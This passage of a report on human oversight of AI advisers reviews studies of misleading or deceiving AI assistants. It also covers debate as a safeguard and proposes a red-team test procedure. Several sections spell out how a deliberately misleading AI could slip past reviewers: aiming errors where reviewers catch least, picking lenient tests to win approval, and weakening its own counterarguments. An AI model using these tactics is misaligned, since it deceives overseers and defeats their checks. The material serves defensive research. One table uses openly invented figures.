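Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a fuller model of this kind and tested it with 48 people who monitored agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Checkpoints cut task time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. These results don't show that people caught more errors. The simple formula also assumes that every check finds the error and that someone can redo the work. Neither assumption holds when an agent has just emailed a customer list to the wrong address, so irreversible steps need approval beforehand, regardless of when the next checkpoint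 is due.

The evidence for grouping similar requests, such as 20 file deletions on one screen, is weaker. Grouping saves clicks and may make an odd item stand out. But it also lets one careless click approve all 20, so the screen should at least let people reject one item without rejecting the rest.

### Planting errors to keep people alert

The last remedy is to make seeded errors, otherwise a way of measuring performance, part of everyday work. Airports do something similar by adding false images of weapons to the X-rays that security staff check. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who handles 200 a day will see about one a week. Adding two harmless fakes a day would give her roughly 11 times as many to find. On the habituation account, the fakes help by breaking up the run of routine requests, while on the other account they help by making the requests worth reading, provided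 that she learns at once when she has missed a fake.

The reasoning is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) planted defects in programming tasks for measurement, to compare how careful people felt with whether they found and fixed the defect. Peters and Scharlau's image-sorting experiment gives some reason for doubt, because people who had encountered many more errors for a while were no better at handling the AI's advice afterwards. Reviewers might also come to treat any alarming request as a test and refuse it without reporting it.

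A company could test whether practice on planted errors helps reviewers catch other kinds of errors. For a month, it would give half of its reviewers planted errors and immediate feedback. It would then give both halves new kinds of errors, as often as errors occur in ordinary work, and count how many each half caught and how many harmless requests each half refused.

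## Testing the design against advice that misleads on purpose

The errors that companies plant to test reviewers usually imitate honest mistakes, such as a wrong dose in a patient's summary. An adviser that misleads on purpose makes a different kind of error, and reviewers who are good at catching honest mistakes may be bad at catching it.

One reason is that a misleading adviser can concentrate on the kinds of errors reviewers tend to miss. Suppose reviewers catch 80% of wrong dates, 70% of wrong names and 30% of cases where the AI leaves out an important fact. If an honest adviser makes all three errors equally often, reviewers catch 60% of them overall. A misleading adviser that has learned what reviewers miss would only leave out facts, and the same reviewers using the same display would catch 30% of its errors.

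An AI that misleads on purpose can also make its errors more convincing by choosing the confidence figure, reasons and quotations to fit its wrong answer. Most experiments on how advice is displayed don't tailor these details to support the errors. Even the biased model in Adam and colleagues' crisis-line experiment gave no reasons for its suggestions.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether an AI adviser could use explanations alone to make people trust wrong answers. More than 200 people saw right answers with ordinary explanations and wrong answers with explanations written to persuade, and reported nearly the same trust in both. The misleading explanations worked best when they resembled expert writing, with citations or statistics and a neutral tone. They also worked better in medicine and business than in mathematics and law, perhaps because readers can check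 a chain of reasoning more easily than a statistic. The experiment measured stated trust, not how often people caught the wrong answers.

An adviser may not need special techniques to mislead people. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports a trial with 233 people in which AI agents with a hidden goal shifted participants' preferences toward harmful options. Agents that also used established manipulation strategies did no more harm. A filter that looks for flattery or emotional pressure could therefore miss much of the misleading advice.

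Users' opinions of the adviser are a poor safeguard too. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* compared an AI that argued for conspiracy theories with one that argued against them. In the 2026 experiment, people rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84), and the AI that made those arguments raised their trust in AI more. People had chosen theories they already found partly credible, so this AI was also the one that agreed with them.

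### How selected evidence steers a rational reader

Even if a designer removes the explanation and the confidence figure, the adviser can still choose the evidence. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that choosing the evidence can be enough to steer a reader who reasons perfectly. In its example, a prosecutor decides which investigation to carry out before a judge gives a verdict. The same calculation applies to an AI agent whose proposals need approval.

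Suppose 30% of the agent's proposals are safe, and the reviewer approves a proposal if she thinks it is at least 50% likely to be safe. With no further information, she rejects everything. The agent's goal is to get as many approvals as possible. It can choose which safety test to run, but it must report the result truthfully. It picks a test that passes every safe proposal and three sevenths of the unsafe ones.

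| Out of 100 proposals | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| 30 safe | 30 | 0 |
| 70 unsafe | 30 | 40 |

Of the 60 proposals that pass, 30 are safe, so a proposal that passes has a 50% chance of being safe, and the reviewer approves it. She therefore approves 60% of all proposals, half of them unsafe, even if she knows exactly how the test works and why the agent chose it.

The test result is true, but it doesn't improve her decisions. She decides correctly on 70 of 100 proposals, the same as when she rejected them all. With a perfect test, she would have approved only the 30 safe ones.

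More generally, if a share *p* of proposals is safe and the reviewer's threshold *t* is higher than *p*, the agent can win approval for at most *p*/*t* of its proposals. At a threshold of 90%, that is 0.3/0.9, or about 33 of every 100 proposals, and only about three of those 33 are unsafe. A high threshold therefore limits how many unsafe proposals the agent can get approved by selecting evidence. In the model, it doesn't make the reviewer reject any safe proposals, because the agent responds by choosing a stricter test that still passes all of them. A real agent may have no such test, in which case she would reject safe proposals too.

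Kamenica and Gentzkow also proved that an adviser can achieve the same outcomes by choosing the evidence as by giving a plain recommendation that the reader always follows. For a perfectly rational reader, then, hiding the verdict does not reduce the influence of an adviser that still picks the evidence. Hiding it seemed to protect the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment, but that assistant was not designed to choose misleading quotations.

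Real advisers can do things the model doesn't allow. An agent might run ten tests and report only the one that passed, or hide how lenient its test is. Bare information therefore protects the reader only if she, or someone independent of the adviser, can choose what to look up. Suppose the reviewer doesn't know the test is lenient, but picks five approved proposals at random and has someone else examine them thoroughly. The chance that all five are safe is (½)⁵, or about 3%, so she would almost certainly discover the problem. A fact-checker could similarly use a search box that the assistant doesn't control.

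### A helpful assistant that turns

People often don't check an AI assistant's answers even when they can, particularly once they trust it. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people three rounds of questions about short news and history videos. Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos. One group had a helpful assistant for the first two rounds, and then the researchers replaced it, without telling them, with one that gave plausible wrong answers.

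In that third round, people who hadn't watched the part of the video with the answer were right only about 20% of the time, compared with about 50% for people with no assistant who had skipped the relevant part of a longer video. The deceiving assistant reduced accuracy much less among people who had watched the relevant part, by 5 to 9 percentage points compared with having no assistant. People chose whether to watch, so the watchers may also have been more careful in general.

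People's confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether they had no assistant, a helpful one or a deceiving one, so it was almost no use as a sign that they were being misled. A few people did become suspicious. With short videos, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 15.7% of questions when it was deceiving them, compared with 7.9% when it was helpful. Møller and colleagues stress that their result reflects trust built over two good rounds, and that an assistant that deceived from the start might have had less effect. The pattern they tested is more worrying for a designer, because a system that misled people from the first day would be less likely to pass a trial.

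Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar result in conversation. In their first experiment, 123 students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. They learned the right answer after each conversation. One group's assistant was right in the first four conversations. For 24 students in this group, the assistant then used the fifth conversation to argue against a correct answer they had already given, and it persuaded 96% of them. All the students had been told that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically. The 96% figure is close to a worst case, because the fifth question was one the student had been unsure about.

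Feedback helped people resist an assistant that was always wrong, but they still sometimes followed it. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that people who learned the right answers came to follow a helpful assistant 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, people followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time, so they showed no sign of having learned which to trust. Even with feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of students in the first experiment on the question they were unsure about.

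The students also couldn't tell deception from error. Those whose assistant was consistently wrong rated accidental mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely explanations (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). A company's only sign of a misaligned system may therefore be a reviewer's report that "the AI gets things wrong", and someone with access to the system has to investigate why.

### Telling people how good the adviser is

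If people can't judge how good an adviser is, the designer could tell them. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person. Participants guessed which contestant was telling the truth, saw an AI's choice, and could switch to it. The AI was right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Only some participants knew the AI's accuracy.

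The best adviser improved people's results whether or not they knew its accuracy. With the worst adviser, people who didn't know its accuracy did significantly worse than they had alone, while those who knew it did not. The middling adviser produced no significant change in either case. People had expected the AI to spot lies better than the two weaker advisers did, which seems to explain why they relied too much on those advisers.

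Disclosure worked here because the researchers gave people an accurate figure for the adviser's accuracy. In a real product, someone other than the adviser would have to measure that figure, and even a correct average can hide deliberate errors. An assistant that gives honest advice on 950 routine purchases but steers the 50 largest to a favoured supplier is still 95% accurate. A company could publish accuracy separately for the most expensive decisions, but this might not reveal the errors if the adviser chose its targets by something other than price.

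### Two advisers on opposite sides

Another defence is debate, in which two advisers argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They reasoned that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer. That answer is wrong half the time, and the person deciding doesn't know when.

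In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people judge questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. The advisers, mostly from a university debating team, had read the stories and could reveal short quotations, which the software verified. Single advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. This is the selection problem from the persuasion model, and in a debate, an opponent can solve it by quoting what the first adviser left out. Debates were about a third shorter than sessions with a single adviser.

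*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the contest with AI advisers and stories from the same collection. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views of the pandemic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology.

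| Experiment | Advisers | Judges correct, one adviser | Judges correct, two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

Debate came out about ten points ahead in four of the five comparisons. The newest result, from Carro and colleagues, is weaker than it looks. Judges who saw debates improved significantly, from 41.3% to 57.6%, while those with one adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group happened to start lower, and guessing would score 50%. The percentages imply 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the other, too few to rule out chance as the reason for the gap in final scores.

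The COVID-19 experiment gives the clearest evidence of what a wrong adviser can do alone. Only 49.3% of judges who started with the right answer kept it when the single adviser argued against it. Calculated from the published counts, the accuracy of judges with one adviser rose from about 62% to 84% when the adviser was right and fell from 61% to 37% when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of cases in which the adviser is right, a single adviser matches debate's 70% accuracy when 84*a* + 37(1 − *a*) = 70, or when *a* is about 70%. A company with a more accurate adviser would still need debate if it misleads on purpose, because the adviser's errors may all fall on the decisions that matter most.

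### When the contest helps

Debate depends on evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is true, and the judge couldn't tell. Si and colleagues' workers had this problem when they judged the false claim about Joe Torre's career wins, because they read two arguments and no source. Debate also seems to help most when the advisers know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of the story.

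For debate to help a judge, the honest side has to argue well. GPT-4's debates in 2023 gave no advantage over a single adviser, probably because it quoted little new evidence and often repeated itself. In Khan and colleagues' debates, judges' mistakes most often came from weak arguments by the debater with the right answer. In their tests with AI models as judges, more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate.

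Debates also need time. Two experiments from 2022 that allowed only one or two turns of argument found no benefit for human readers. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges stopped after a single round in 25% of the debates they got wrong, before either side could answer the other. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes per claim, which is far too long for someone who checks hundreds of sentences a day but may be reasonable for checking a large payment or a change to a hospital's drug protocol.

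Several judges together can be more accurate than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' answers in a confidence-weighted vote, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results, and some models became less accurate after reading a debate.

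A cheaper imitation is to have one model write the case for and against its own answer. Jain and colleagues found no benefit from such a display. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, had more success with hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems that their participants couldn't solve. Half the AI's answers were wrong. These are the catch rates implied by the published figures:

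| Display | Catch rate | False override rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47% | 39% | 0.2 |
| Case for the answer | 42% | 25% | 0.5 |
| The model's full reasoning | 45% | 24% | 0.6 |
| Cases for and against | 53% | 32% | 0.5 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided display helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The d′ values, which measure this ability, don't support that conclusion, because showing the model's full reasoning did about as well. The two-sided display mainly made people less willing to accept an answer. People who saw it caught more wrong answers, but with 25 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

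A misaligned model could also defeat this display by writing a weak case against its own recommendation, so the opposing case has to come from a model that is trying to win. In all the debate experiments, the researchers made sure that one side argued for the correct answer, and Khan and colleagues point out that their models had been trained to be honest. Two copies of a misaligned model might both leave out the fact that matters, and if both assigned answers are wrong, winning the debate doesn't show that an answer is right. An opponent from a different developer, with its own access to the sources, would be less likely to share the first adviser's aims or blind spots.

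### A test procedure

A company can test its display by playing the part of a misleading adviser:

1. The testers collect past cases with known answers, including some where a mistake would be expensive.
2. For each seeded error, they write several arguments for the wrong answer, try them on a few readers and keep the most convincing. The quotations should be genuine, with the deception in what the adviser leaves out.
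3. They prepare right recommendations with equal care. Otherwise reviewers could learn to reject anything that looks polished, and the trial would overstate how well they detect deception.
4. The adviser gives good advice for a long stretch before the first misleading case, as in the video study.
5. A separate group judges the same cases unaided, with the same time and the same search tools.

The second step matters because first drafts of misleading advice make the test too easy to pass. Khan and colleagues produced their most persuasive advisers by generating 16 versions of each argument and having another model pick the best. A company can do the same cheaply.

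The testers should record both whether reviewers notice the deception and what they decide, because someone can flag a message and still do what it suggests, or resist it without noticing anything wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment on manipulative chatbot messages, measured both. Each participant saw 28 messages from an assistant, ten of which followed a manipulative script. The researchers counted how many of those ten messages participants flagged, and how often participants chose the option the script favoured. However, ten in 28 is a far higher share of manipulative messages than reviewers would meet in ordinary work.

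Testers can find out which part of the display leads people to miss bad recommendations by varying what the misleading adviser controls. This example uses invented catch rates for a task with two possible answers.

| What the misleading adviser controls | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (people work unaided) | 70% |
| The verdict | 62% |
| The verdict and confidence figure | 56% |
| The verdict, confidence figure and explanation | 48% |
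| All of these and the choice of evidence | 25% |
| The same, but reviewers also have their own search tool | 58% |

Here, the choice of evidence lowers the catch rate the most, by 23 points, and an independent search tool raises it by 33. The company should therefore pay for the search tool before it rewrites the explanations. Reviewers with the tool still catch fewer errors than unaided people, so this display remains worse than no advice when the adviser is misleading. If six groups are too many, the testers can start with the unaided group and the groups in the last two rows.

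Testers should report how often reviewers catch each kind of error, because an adviser trying to mislead reviewers would concentrate on the kind they catch least often. After changing the display, testers need to write new errors aimed at the new version. For example, an argument that relied on a missing quotation will fail once reviewers can search, but one that relies on a source the search ranks first may succeed.

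Participants should agree beforehand to a study that may involve deception. Afterwards, they should learn the correct answers, especially when the false claims concern health or money. Jones and colleagues gave each student a full list of the questions with the correct answers.
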